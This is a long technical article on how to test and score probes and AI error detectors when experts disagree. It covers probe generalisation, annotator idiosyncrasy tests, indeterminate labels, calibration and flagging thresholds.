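The medical study that compared logistic regression with the difference of means also tested how well probes carry over to new material. The probes in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* learned from 400 exam questions in textbook style and had an average AUROC of 0.775 on held-out ones. Their performance fell by different amounts when the researchers changed one thing at a time:

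| What changed | Average fall in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Medical specialty | 0.03 |
| Style of writing | 0.10 |
| Exam collection, to MMLU's medical questions | 0.12 |
| Exam collection, to MedMCQA | 0.21 |

On MedMCQA, a collection of Indian entrance-exam questions, the AUROCs were between 0.52 and 0.60. Rewriting some of the questions in the format of the original exam made almost no difference (0.559 against 0.561). By elimination, the researchers suspect that the low scores come from differences in how each exam's writers make up wrong options. A probe trained on one exam may partly learn what that exam's writers consider a plausible mistake, which is a kind of annotator idiosyncrasy.

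Here too, the probe may be following the model's own judgement. The model had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether each answer was medically correct, and the probe used the activations from just before it did so. On the two larger models, the probability of "yes" had almost the same AUROC as the probe. That would be expected if the probe were detecting the coming "yes" or "no", but two detectors can have equal AUROCs and make different mistakes. A comparison like Lu's, on cases where the model and the exam key disagree, would give a clearer result. Almost all the questions had a settled answer, so the study doesn't show what such probes do when doctors disagree.

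### The same test for expert consensus

Lu's design carries over to expert opinion by replacing the model's judgement with the majority view of a panel. No study described here has run this version, so the following steps are a proposal:

1. Collect statements whose truth someone has established without relying on a vote of experts.
2. Ask a panel to judge each statement using only the evidence that was available before it was settled.
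3. Find the conflict cases, which are true statements that most experts rejected and false ones that most accepted.
4. Fit the probe on other statements, freeze it, and calculate its AUROC for truth on the conflict cases.
5. Ask the language model for its own judgement of each statement.

The last step matters because language models learn from text that experts write. If the model agrees with the majority on every conflict case, a probe that follows the model looks exactly like one that follows the experts. Dividing the conflict cases by the model's judgement separates the three targets. An ideal probe for each target would have these AUROCs for truth:

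| What the probe follows | Cases where the model sides with the majority | Cases where the model sides with the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1 | 1 |
| Majority opinion | 0 | 0 |
| The model's judgement | 0 | 1 |

Real probes will fall somewhere in between. Someone who uses a probe alongside expert advice may care less about the conflict cases than about whether the probe scores true statements above false ones among those that most experts accept. If it does, it adds information to the experts' view even if it ranks the conflict cases backwards.

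The test needs a fair number of conflict cases, because with only 10 true and 10 false ones, a probe unrelated to either target would have an AUROC between about 0.24 and 0.76 (95% range). The range is 0.35 to 0.65 with 30 of each and 0.42 to 0.58 with 100 of each. The true and false cases should also match in topic, length and difficulty, or the probe may separate them by one of those. The majority of a five-expert panel can easily differ from the majority of the profession, so a larger panel should label each conflict case. Testing whether the probe has instead learned the habits of one panel requires annotators who labelled none of its training data.

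### Where conflict cases come from

Beliefs that experts have since abandoned are plentiful and easy to collect, but their main weakness, as in the aether example, is that most of the training text may already agree with the corrected view. A developer can avoid this by using beliefs that experts abandoned after the language model's training data ended, so that the majority opinion in that data is wrong. Such cases are rare, and the training data may not contain enough information to identify the right answer. A low AUROC could then result from that missing information rather than from the probe following consensus.

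Reversed rulings, such as those where the Grand Chamber departs from a Chamber, are a steady source of dated legal disagreements. But a reversal may change the law instead of correcting a mistake about it, and Hart and Dworkin would disagree about which happened in Burr's case. Reversed rulings are therefore good conflict cases if the target is the higher court's ruling, but doubtful ones if it is legal truth. As with other legal labels, each statement needs a date and a named court.

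In medicine, a later observation can settle a question without another opinion. If most radiologists call a tumour benign and the biopsy finds cancer, their opinion conflicts with something close to a fact. But doctors order biopsies mainly when they already suspect cancer, so tumours that everyone confidently called harmless rarely enter the data. Outcomes are also better for checking factual claims than for checking advice. If an operation succeeds in 95% of patients and one patient dies, the prediction that this patient would survive was false, but the advice to have the operation may still have been sound.

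Planted errors are the easiest to produce in large numbers. A developer takes a correct answer, changes a dose or a date, and knows exactly what is wrong. When reviewers miss the change, their labels conflict with the truth. Cecil and Freedman's first reviewers missed most errors, so such cases are easy to find. But most of those reviewers would accept the correction once someone pointed it out. The test can therefore distinguish a probe that follows truth from one that follows careless labels, but not from one that follows informed expert opinion. The way someone writes wrong answers can also strongly affect a probe's score, as it did on MedMCQA. The developer should also use the same editing program to make harmless changes to correct answers, so that the probe can't succeed by recognising edited text.

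In medicine, later observations are the best of these sources for testing whether a probe follows truth or informed opinion, but none of the sources works as well in law. Using several sources helps because they have different weaknesses. If a probe passes tests based on refuted beliefs, biopsies and planted errors, it is unlikely to have relied on the same shortcut in all three.

### From settled questions to open ones

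If a probe does well on all of these tests, a hospital would like to use it where specialists still disagree. The simplest argument for doing so is that the probe has been right before when the majority was wrong, so it may be right again. The argument is stronger when the open question resembles the settled ones, for instance when it concerns the same kind of tumour. The fall of only 0.03 between medical specialties is encouraging, but Lu's reversals between subjects and the fall of 0.21 between two exams show that a small change of material can greatly change the results.

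Even without any change of material, success on conflict cases can give a misleading impression of how much weight a dissenting probe deserves. Suppose the majority of experts is right on 90 questions out of 100, and the probe is right on 80% of questions whether or not the majority is:

Majority wrong, probe disagrees with it: 10 × 0.8 = 8  
Majority right, probe disagrees with it: 90 × 0.2 = 18  
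Share of disagreements in which the probe is right: 8 / (8 + 18) = 31%

The probe looks excellent on the 10 conflict cases because the developer chose cases in which the majority was wrong. Nobody knows whether the majority is wrong on a new question, and the majority's answer would still be more likely than the probe's to be right.

Perfect aliasing also occurs between "true" and "true, and supported by evidence that people could find". The two agree on every test item, because an item can be labelled only if somebody has established its answer. A probe that has learned to recognise claims with good evidence behind them will therefore pass the test, even though that evidence may not exist yet for a contested item. Adding conflict cases cannot separate the two, because a developer would need reliable labels for questions that nobody can settle.

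Some open questions will be answered later, so a developer can record a frozen probe's scores on disputed treatments today and compare them with clinical trial results in five years. This is a fairer test than one built from old mistakes, because nobody can select the cases after seeing who was wrong. It still covers only questions that someone will be able to answer, and researchers tend to run trials where they expect a clear result.

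No trial will settle what the insurance clause means. If Hart is right that the law leaves some questions of this kind open, there may be no true answer, and a confident score would then reflect something other than truth. If Dworkin is right, the clause has a correct reading, and a score from a probe with a good record on similar clauses would be some evidence for that reading. The five lawyers would still have to weigh the score against the arguments they already have, because it comes without reasons they could examine.

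## Testing whether a detector has learned its annotators

Annotator idiosyncrasy is easier to test for than truth, because the developer needs no answer key, only labels from other competent experts.

Most of the tests below go back to Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), who asked in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* whether language models learn the habits of the people who create their training data. They used BERT, a small language model, and three data sets: OpenBookQA (5,457 science questions from 84 annotators), CommonsenseQA (11,096 questions from 132) and MNLI (402,517 sentence pairs from 380).

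### Hold out whole annotators

Geva and colleagues held out the data from five annotators for testing, trained on the rest, and compared the accuracy with that on a random split of the same size, in which the same people supply the training and test data. In OpenBookQA, accuracy fell for all five groups of annotators, by between 12.4 and 23.3 points. The largest drop is imprecise because that group had written only about 44 questions, but the average drop was still 16.7 points. Results on the other data sets were mixed. Accuracy fell by up to 9.5 points in CommonsenseQA and 4.6 in MNLI, but rose for some groups.

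Accuracy could also fall because the held-out annotators wrote harder questions. To check this, the researchers took one productive annotator at a time and moved 10% to 30% of that person's questions into the training data, keeping the training set the same size. If the questions were just harder, a few more examples should have helped little. Accuracy on the annotator's remaining questions rose quickly in OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, by 10 to 20 points, but barely changed in MNLI.

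These results apply only partly to experts who grade AI answers. Geva and colleagues' annotators wrote the questions, so the model could learn their favourite phrases and how they made up wrong options. A lawyer who labels an AI system's statement an error has not written any of it. *You Are What You Annotate* (2023) ran a similar test with people who only labelled texts, training on 70% of the annotators and testing on the other 30%. Accuracy fell little or not at all on most data sets with many annotators, including ones about emotions and humour, although one method did much worse on sentiment.

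With graders, a developer can run a cleaner test, because several people can label the same item:

1. Divide the annotators into two groups, and set aside some items for both groups to label.
2. Train the detector on the first group's labels for the other items.
3. Score it on the items set aside, first against the first group's labels and then against the second group's.

Both scores come from the same items, so item difficulty can't explain a difference between them. The items must also be new to the detector. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) used a looser split, which allows the same post, but not the same annotator, in both the training and test data. A detector could then do well on new annotators partly because it had memorized other annotators' labels for the post.

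A low score against the second group might also mean that those annotators were careless or judged something else. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) found that a language model's ratings of summaries had a correlation of 0.55 with those of an expert panel and 0.04 with those of a crowdworker panel. A model 64 times larger did not close the gap, but three experts predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the model did. The experts' ratings distinguished between the systems that wrote the summaries, while the crowdworkers' ratings varied mainly with the article being summarised. A developer therefore needs to know how well people in one group predict the other group's ratings before blaming the detector. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that AI judges often seemed to match or beat people when scored against pooled labels, but that people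 did better overall when the comparison used a matched human baseline.

### Add the annotator's identity

The developer trains the detector twice, once with the annotator's ID attached to each item and once without. If the ID improves accuracy on new items, the annotators differ in ways that a model can learn. In Geva and colleagues' experiments, accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI. A rise from 53.6% to 55.3% on CommonsenseQA could have been due to chance (p = 0.12).

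Annotator-specific models use the same differences. In HealthBench, physicians' general leniency explained only 2.4% of the variance, so an annotator code that captured only leniency would probably help little.

This test misses habits that all the annotators share. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, demonstrated the problem with 60 simulated annotators who compared pairs of answers signed with first names. On average, the annotators favoured names associated with women and names associated with black people. Direct preference optimisation on their choices raised a small language model's probability of signing with a woman's name from 0.50 to 0.96.

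The researchers then added terms for the annotators' bias to the training formula. With one term for the whole panel, the model correctly predicted 69.4% of new votes on pairs whose names differed by gender. Adding a term for each annotator raised this to 74.5%, close to the best possible, but barely changed how often the language model signed with a woman's name (probabilities of 0.55 and 0.54).

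Ferrara and colleagues explain this result mathematically. A model trained without annotators' identities can't represent how individuals differ, but it can represent the bias they share. However, a developer can infer from the votes only how the annotators' biases differ from one another. If everyone's bias towards long answers were higher and the value of length were lower by the same amount, every predicted vote would stay the same. So even with a perfect record of who voted for what, the developer can't tell whether long answers are better or the whole panel merely likes them. To find out, the developer needs judgements from people outside the panel who are known not to have the bias.

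### Guess the annotator

Geva and colleagues also trained BERT to predict which of the most productive annotators wrote each example. Its F1 scores were between 0.76 and 0.91 in CommonsenseQA, but below 0.5 in MNLI. The score was 0.8 for the annotator who wrote 24% of OpenBookQA.

If the developer assigns items to annotators at random, the text of an item should not reveal who labeled it. If a classifier can guess the annotator from the text alone, the assignment was uneven. For example, one lawyer may have received all the marine insurance contracts. A detector trained on these labels can learn that lawyer's habits while appearing to learn about marine insurance, even if its training data doesn't identify the annotators.

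The developer can then give the classifier the label as well as the text. Any improvement means that the grader's labels are recognisable. Under random assignment, this test and the identity test look for the same thing, because

$$I(Y; K \mid X) = I(K; Y \mid X)$$

where $X$ is the text, $Y$ the label, $K$ the annotator, and $I$ the amount of information that one gives about the other. In other words, the annotator's name tells us as much about the label as the label tells us about the name. This test therefore also misses habits that the whole panel shares.

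### Train a second detector

A developer can also have a second panel label the training items, train another detector on those labels, and compare the two detectors' outputs on new items. Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023) did this with individual doctors in *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*. Eleven intensive-care consultants rated how ill the same 60 patients were, on a scale from A to E. The researchers trained a model on each consultant's ratings and ran all 11 models on 2,600 patient records from another data set. Agreement between pairs of models was low, with an average kappa of 0.255.

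Some differences between consultants clearly passed into the models. One consultant had given 10% of the patients an E, the most severe rating, and the model trained on those ratings gave an E to 11.2% of the new records. For another consultant, the figures were 1.7% and 1.5%. But the low kappa reflects slips as well as lasting differences of judgement, because a few slips can change a model considerably when there are only 60 training cases. A useful comparison would be between two models trained on the same consultant's ratings from different occasions.

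The results are easier to interpret if the developer scores both detectors against both panels' labels. If the second panel is merely careless, both detectors will do worse against its labels. If each detector does better against its own panel's labels, each has probably learned something specific to its panel.

The second panel should come from outside the group that wrote the labelling instructions. *Large language model ensemble for automated TNM staging from radiology reports* describes training labels for lung cancer that were consistently more conservative than normal practice. One report mentioned "possible invasion" of an artery in the lung. Two experienced clinicians thought this was enough for T4, the most advanced tumour category, but the annotators did not. Holding out one of those annotators would not reveal the problem if the others followed the same convention.

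### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

A detector may fail on new experts because its annotators had odd habits, or because they belong to a legitimate school of thought. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* tried to explain disagreement between experts by interviewing them. After a 90-minute session to practise and compare ratings, three psychiatrists rated 360 answers that four language models had given to invented mental-health questions. They used eight five-point scales, including ones for potential harm, correctness and empathy.

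Their agreement was poor, with an intraclass correlation between 0.09 and 0.30. This measure estimates how much of the variation in single ratings comes from real differences between answers. They disagreed more about answers that risked supporting suicidal thoughts than about answers to people with ADHD, so an average over all topics can make a detector look safer than it is.

Agreement was lowest on whether an answer made the AI system's limits clear. Alpha on this scale was −0.20, meaning that ratings of the same answer differed more than ratings paired at random. Psychiatrist A's ratings averaged 3.8 and psychiatrist C's averaged 2.1. C applied a fixed standard that almost no answer met, and rated 92% of all the answers 2. C also gave a 2 to 163 (96%) of the 170 answers that A rated 4, but this is close to C's overall rate and so doesn't show direct opposition between them.

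In the interviews, C explained that a high grade required the system to say explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional. A thought it was enough for the system to suggest professional help and not claim to provide therapy. More generally, A put avoiding harm first, B cared most about whether people would go on to seek help, and C emphasised cultural context. The study concludes that the psychiatrists hold coherent but incompatible clinical philosophies.

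C's stated rule does explain C's low ratings. The data are public, so anyone could check whether the 28 answers that C did not rate 2 are the ones with an explicit reminder. The evidence that whole philosophies explain the ratings is weaker. The interviews came after the ratings, so the psychiatrists may have come up with some of their reasons afterwards. The study also cites C's scores for potential harm, the highest of the three, as evidence that C saw the answers as more dangerous. But it describes 5 as the best score on every scale, which would mean that C saw the answers as safer than the other two did. Most importantly, each philosophy has only one representative, so the study can't distinguish a school of thought from one psychiatrist's way of working.

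### Separating a habit from a school of thought

To show that a pattern is more than chance, the developer can have the same person label some items twice. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, compare this with checking annotators against an expert. In their model, an annotator pays attention to a share $\eta$ of the items and guesses on the rest. The chance of giving the same label twice is

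$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\eta(1-\delta)}{2}$$

where $\delta$ allows for changes of mind by a careful annotator. If $\eta$ is 0.8 and $\delta$ is 0.1, the labels match 86% of the time. The chance of agreeing with an expert has the same form, but with $1-\delta$ replaced by a number that shrinks towards zero when opinion is evenly divided. On such items, even a perfectly careful annotator agrees with the expert only about half the time, so an expert check can't distinguish care from guessing.

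Repeated labels can miss a bias, since an annotator who always prefers the longer answer is perfectly consistent. Sylolypavan and colleagues instead measured consistency by how well a model could reproduce a consultant's ratings. Models trained on the ratings of two of the highest-scoring consultants agreed poorly with each other on new patients (kappa 0.27). Both consultants seem to have followed definite rules, but that doesn't show that any other doctor shares them.

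A test for a school of thought therefore needs several experts from each one. The psychiatrists' study recommends asking experts to declare their approach before they start, which suggests the following procedure:

1. Recruit, say, five psychiatrists who put avoiding harm first and five who insist on explicit disclaimers.
2. Have all ten label the same items, and repeat some items a few weeks later.
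3. Hold out one psychiatrist at a time. Train one detector on the other four from the same school and another on four from the opposing school.
4. See which detector better predicts the held-out psychiatrist's labels on new items.

If the detector trained on a psychiatrist's own school usually predicts their labels better than the other detector does, the school's members share a pattern. If a psychiatrist's labels are stable over time but neither detector predicts them, they probably reflect a personal habit. If the labels aren't stable, the psychiatrist may be careless or lack a settled view. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some annotators have no underlying preference to report, and that researchers lack tools to recognise when this is the case.

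Experts who share a pattern can still share a mistake, like the four lawyers who had missed a new judgment. To find out whether a school is defensible, the developer can show the school's reasons to experts from the other school. They may reject C's rule for their own practice but accept that a competent psychiatrist could follow it. If they point out a factual error and C's school withdraws the rule, the developer has no reason to preserve labels based on it.

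### Changes in one rater's state

An annotator's standards may also change during the work. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that people who work for long periods under stress may come to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. If a share $f$ of the labels comes from people in this state, and it raises their probability of preferring such an answer by $\delta$, the overall probability is

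$$\bar{p} = p_0 + f\delta$$

where $p_0$ is the probability without stress. For example, if stress affects 20% of the labels and adds 15 percentage points, a preference of 50% becomes 53%. A reward model would learn a gap of about 0.12. With a weak penalty for moving away from the original model ($\beta$ = 0.1), optimisation would multiply the odds of the supportive answer by about 3.3.

Collecting more labels under the same conditions would not remove this shift. If those conditions also make colleagues' labels more alike, the data contain less information than the same number of independent labels would. For example, with 1,000 raters in teams of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 within teams, the labels provide only about as much information as 48 independent ones.

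These numbers are all illustrative. Nobody has measured the effect in preference data, and the evidence that annotation work causes strain comes mainly from people who moderate violent or abusive content. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk outline an audit that would measure features such as how early an answer offers validation. They plan to try it on three training stages of one open language model. The trial would test whether the measurements are reliable, but not whether the raters' state caused any differences.

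One way to test whether working conditions affect annotators' choices would be to give each person some of the same items early and late in a shift, in random order. If people's choices moved in the same direction by the end of the shift, working conditions would be a likely cause. This test is more direct than holding out annotators, which would not expose the effect if the new annotators worked under the same conditions.

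### A perfect score that depends on the annotators

Suppose five lawyers each label 200 statements about insurance contracts. The developer gives A the motor policies, B home, C travel, D marine and E health. In each set, all five would label 150 statements the same way. The other 50 claim that a disputed exclusion applies. A, B and C read exclusions narrowly and label these statements "error", while D and E read them broadly and label them "correct".

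With a random split, the training set includes statements about all five types of policy. The detector learns to flag disputed statements about motor, home and travel policies and to pass those about marine and health policies. The test statements follow the same pattern, so the detector scores 100%.

Now the developer holds out one lawyer at a time. Assume that the detector handles disputed statements about an unfamiliar type of policy as most of the other four lawyers would, and guesses if they are evenly divided:

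| Lawyer held out | Other four on disputed statements | Disputed statements right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B or C | 2 "error", 2 "correct" | About 25 of 50 | 87.5% |
| D or E | 3 "error", 1 "correct" | 0 of 50 | 75% |

The average is 82.5%. The unfamiliar type of policy might explain part of the fall from 100%, so the developer also asks D to label A's 200 motor statements. The detector from the random split, which was trained on many motor policies, matches A's labels on all 200 statements but D's on only 150.

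## Scoring and using a detector without a single answer key

If lawyers A and D are both competent, the accuracy of the detector in the last example could be 100% or 75%, depending on which labels are acceptable for the 50 disputed statements. Ordinary accuracy uses one label per item, so it can't count both lawyers' readings as acceptable.

### Items with more than one acceptable label

*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2024) calls a task indeterminate if some of its items have more than one correct response. This can happen when the instructions are ambiguous, leaving out information a reader needs to settle on one interpretation. For example, when asked whether "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory, an American may answer no, thinking of fans of the Green Bay Packers football team, while a Dutch reader may answer yes, thinking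 of a slur from the Second World War.

Instructions can also be vague about where to draw the line. If a developer asks doctors to flag "serious" errors, two doctors may understand an answer the same way and still disagree about whether a slightly wrong dose is serious.

The valid response set, $V$, contains every response that is correct under at least one reasonable interpretation. The usual score $M$ is the probability that a system's answer $\hat{Y}$ equals the gold label. Guerdan and colleagues replace it with the probability that the answer is in the set:

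$$M = P(\hat{Y} = Y_{\text{gold}}) \qquad\qquad M^* = P(\hat{Y} \in V)$$

In their simulation, $M$ was lower than $M^*$, and the gap grew with the share of indeterminate items. This follows almost directly from the definitions, because if the gold label is in the set, any answer that matches it counts under both scores, and other answers can count only under $M^*$. But if the labellers made a mistake and the gold label is outside the set, $M$ can be too high.

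Finding the valid responses for every item takes a lot of work, so the researchers also propose limits on the true score. Suppose a detector matches the gold label on 80 of 100 statements, and all the gold labels are acceptable. If the developer estimates that 15 statements have two acceptable labels but doesn't know which, all 15 could be among the 20 mismatches, so the true score is between 80% and 95%. If the developer can identify the 15 and only 6 of them are mismatches, the upper limit falls to 86%.

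The researchers suggest finding such items by looking for low agreement among raters. This is risky because raters may also disagree on items that are merely hard, and a developer who accepted both labels on one of those would score the detector as correct even when it missed a real error.

Clear instructions don't remove every dispute either. If the five lawyers still disagree about the insurance clause, both labels may be acceptable, depending on whether hard cases have right answers.

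### Picking one label or listing every reasonable one

A single expert may also find both "error" and "correct" reasonable labels. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) compare forced choice, which requires the expert to give one label, with response-set elicitation, which asks for every label that could reasonably apply.

Let $\theta_E$ be the share of experts who accept only "error" and $\theta_{EC}$ the share who accept both labels. If a fraction $f$ of the experts who accept both would pick "error" when forced to choose, then

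$$P(\text{picks "error"}) = \theta_E + f\,\theta_{EC} \qquad\qquad P(\text{accepts "error"}) = \theta_E + \theta_{EC}$$

Two panels can make the same forced choices and hold quite different views. In this example, $f$ is one-half:

| | Some experts accept both | No expert accepts both |
|---|---|---|
| Accept only "error" | 40% | 55% |
| Accept only "correct" | 30% | 45% |
| Accept both | 30% | 0% |
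| Pick "error" when forced | 55% | 55% |
| Accept "error" | 70% | 55% |
| Accept "correct" | 60% | 45% |

A filter that blocks a statement when at least 60% of experts accept "error" would block it for the panel on the left but not the one on the right. Nobody could tell from the forced choices which panel had voted.

Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices reveal the response sets only if the task is fully specified, meaning that raters have a separate option for every combination of acceptable labels. For a yes-or-no question, the developer can add "maybe" and tell raters to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable. But a fully specified task can still measure the wrong thing. In the 2024 framework's example, raters are told to call a comment derogatory only if it contains a word from a fixed list. Every comment then has one right label under the instructions, but how well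 the labels identify derogatory comments depends on the list.

Some evidence suggests that people accept labels they did not pick. In *DyMT-ESB* (2026), a study of social bias in conversations with language models, annotators revisited the items where they had disagreed with an AI judge, read its labels and reasons, and found many of the labels acceptable. *DyMT-ESB* warns against treating this as independent agreement, since the judge's reasons may have persuaded the annotators.

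#### How the metric changes which judge wins

Guerdan and colleagues score a judge on response sets by comparing the share of people who accept each label with the judge's share for that label. They add up the squared differences, so a lower score is better. If 70% of people accept "error" and 60% accept "correct", a judge with shares of 60% for both gets 0.1² + 0² = 0.01.

They tested this score and many common agreement metrics on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. They asked language models for both kinds of answer, ten times per item, and used each metric to select a judge. They then measured how well the selected judge matched people's decisions about which texts to block, and how well it estimated the share of texts with a property such as toxicity.

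In the final version of their study, with nine commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues found that judges selected by forced-choice metrics performed up to 31% worse than those selected by response sets. In an earlier version with eight models, Mistral Small ranked first for toxicity by response sets but seventh by forced choice. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which ranked first by forced choice, was 30% less consistent with people's blocking decisions than Mistral Small. The metric didn't always matter, though. On one task about whether a sentence follows from another, the judge with the highest Cohen's kappa also estimated prevalence best.

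The researchers simulated the human response sets in these experiments because the original raters had picked only one label each. They assumed a probability that someone who picked the negative label, such as "not toxic", would also have accepted the positive one. They tried values in the range they had measured for the AI judges, which on one task ran from 0.10 to 0.53. The experiments therefore show how badly forced choice can mislead if people resemble the models in this respect, but not how often it does.

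The best forced-choice metric, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the judge's probabilities from people's votes, did nearly as well as response sets until the assumed probability reached 0.2 to 0.3. Collecting both forced-choice answers and response sets for only 100 items worked almost as well as collecting response sets for all of them. That may be harder with real people, because the simulation applied the same probability to every item in a task. Listing every reasonable label also takes raters more effort than choosing one.

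### One split vote and two detectors

Most existing data sets contain only forced choices, so a developer usually has to score a detector against a split vote. Take a statement that 60% of experts call an error. One detector gives it a score of 0.60 and another gives it 0.95. Both match the majority, so they are equally accurate. Their cross-entropies against the vote are

Score of 0.60: −(0.6 × ln 0.60 + 0.4 × ln 0.40) = 0.67  
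Score of 0.95: −(0.6 × ln 0.95 + 0.4 × ln 0.05) = 1.23

Lower loss is better, so the detector that reproduces the experts' split scores better. Its loss of 0.67 comes entirely from the experts' disagreement. Subtracting 0.67 from each detector's loss gives its Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for this detector and 0.56 for the other.

The result changes if the developer scores the same detectors against a single label:

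| Reference | Loss for 0.60 | Loss for 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| The 60–40 vote | 0.67 | 1.23 |
| "Error" | 0.51 | 0.05 |
| "Correct" | 0.92 | 3.00 |

The confident detector was much better if a later observation proves that the statement was an error, and much worse if it proves that the statement was correct. Cross-entropy against the vote is therefore a good measure for a detector meant to predict expert opinion, but it penalises a detector that correctly answers a question on which experts are divided.

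### Why expert agreement is not a ceiling

A detector can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other, so agreement between experts is not the upper limit on its score, though developers sometimes treat it as one. On the 60–40 statement, which 60% of experts call an error, two randomly chosen experts agree 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. A detector that answers "error" agrees with a randomly chosen expert 60% of the time and with the majority of the profession every time.

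The best possible score depends on what the developer compares the detector with. Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, separates three cases: a random annotator's label, the majority label, and the whole distribution of labels. On the 60–40 statement, the best results are 60% accuracy, 100% accuracy and a cross-entropy of 0.67. (With a small panel, the majority label is itself partly a matter of luck, so a detector can't always match it.)

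*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024) estimated an upper limit for models from how closely one person's answers match the group's combined answers, and warned that models might exceed this limit because it was only an estimate. But a model could exceed even an exact figure, because a good prediction of the group's answers leaves out the slips and habits in one person's answers.

A few votes per item also give a poor estimate of the best possible score. If a profession is split 60–40, three randomly chosen members will agree unanimously 28% of the time, which makes the question look more settled than it is. Inoshita studied GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments labelled for emotion by an average of 3.41 people each. Estimates of the unavoidable share of one classifier's error ranged from 38% to 103%, depending on the statistical method. A share above 100% is impossible, so at least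 one method overestimated the disagreement. The only claim that passed all of Inoshita's checks was that at least about 33% of the error was unavoidable. That figure applies only to those annotators, instructions, context and labels, and it might change if annotators saw more of the conversation.

If the target is truth, agreement limits how accurate the experts can be, but not how accurate a detector can be. Two experts agree whenever they are both right, so experts who often disagree can't all be right very often. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) turns this into an upper limit on the average accuracy $\bar{a}$ of $K$ annotators:

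$$\bar{a} \le \sqrt{\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} P(\ell_i = \ell_j)}$$

Here $\ell_i$ is annotator $i$'s label, and each annotator agrees with themselves 100% of the time. The formula assumes that one annotator being right doesn't make another less likely to be right. If every pair in a panel of five agrees on 70% of statements, the panel's average accuracy is at most √((5 × 1 + 20 × 0.7) / 25) = 87%. A detector that was right on 90% of those statements would therefore be more accurate than the average panel member. High agreement doesn't guarantee a minimum accuracy.

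### From a score to a flag

A detector's user has to decide what to do with a score. Let a false alarm cost $c_F$, a missed error cost $c_M$, and a correct decision cost nothing. If the probability of an error is $p$, flagging the statement costs $(1-p)\,c_F$ on average, and letting it pass costs $p\,c_M$. Flagging is cheaper when

$$p > \frac{c_F}{c_F + c_M}$$

If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the detector should flag a statement when the probability that it is wrong exceeds 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2. For 100 statements that each have a 30% chance of being wrong, flagging them all produces about 70 false alarms, while passing them all produces about 30 misses, which are as bad as 120 false alarms.

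*Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) derives the threshold the same way and states that the scores must be calibrated. A detector is calibrated if 30% of the statements it scores at 0.3 are errors. A developer can check this only against labels, so if the detector is calibrated on expert votes, a score of 0.3 means that experts vote "error" 30% of the time.

To compare detectors at a chosen threshold $t$, medical researchers use net benefit, which subtracts false alarms from caught errors after weighting them by their relative cost:

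$$\text{Net benefit} = \frac{TP}{N} - \frac{FP}{N} \times \frac{t}{1-t}$$

$TP$ is the number of errors caught, $FP$ the number of false alarms and $N$ the number of statements. At a threshold of 0.2, each false alarm counts a quarter as much as a caught error. Suppose that a detector flags 200 of 1,000 statements, and that one panel calls 80 of the flagged statements errors while another panel calls 120 of them errors:

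Labels from one panel: 80/1,000 − 120/1,000 × 0.25 = 0.05  
Labels from the other panel: 120/1,000 − 80/1,000 × 0.25 = 0.10

The same flags have twice the net benefit under the other panel's labels. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that a perfect detector's net benefit also depends on how common errors are. This makes results from data sets with different error rates hard to compare.

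If users differ in how they weigh false alarms against missed errors, the developer can report net benefit over a range of thresholds. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) proves that, with suitable rescaling, the area between the resulting curve and its maximum equals a familiar loss, such as cross-entropy, with predictions restricted to that range.

### Two meanings of 0.6

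The threshold formula requires the probability that a statement is wrong, but a detector trained on soft labels predicts the share of experts who would call it wrong. For example, two of three general practitioners rejected the claim about taking two drugs together, yet the Dawid-Skene calculation gave it only a 29% chance of being an error. A vote share of 0.6 therefore doesn't by itself justify telling a user that a statement is wrong, even if the threshold is 0.2.

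A developer can apply the formula to vote shares by redefining the harms it weighs. If a miss means that a user acts on a statement and their own doctor then objects, the right probability to use is the share of doctors who would object. The developer should then word the flag to say that many doctors would object, not that the statement is false.

Even as a prediction of expert votes, a score of 0.6 can mean two things. Experts may be split 60–40 on whether the statement is an error, or they may all agree while the detector is 60% confident that their answer is "error". *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (2025) similarly distinguishes a model's uncertainty from a problem's ambiguity, because a model can be unsure about a clear question that is too hard for it.

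A detector's score of 0.6 can mean that experts are split 60–40 on each statement, or that they are unanimous on each statement but the detector can't predict which way. Cross-entropy can't distinguish these cases, since 0.6 is the best score in both. To tell them apart, the developer can collect two independent expert verdicts on each of a few hundred statements that score about 0.6. The two verdicts will agree about 52% of the time in the first case and every time in the second. A result in between suggests a mixture, and the developer may then need a second model that predicts disagreement.

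### Flagging, abstaining, reporting a dispute and referring

When a score of 0.6 means "probably an error", the cheapest response may be to ask a person. With costs of 1 for a false alarm and 4 for a miss, and a reviewer who can settle the question at a cost of 0.3, the average costs are

Flag: 0.4 × 1 = 0.4  
Let pass: 0.6 × 4 = 2.4  
Refer: 0.3

Referring a statement for review is the best option when its probability of error is between 0.075 and 0.7. Above that range, flagging it without a review is better, and below that range, letting it pass is better. The calculation assumes that the reviewer is always right, so the range shrinks if reviewers often miss errors.

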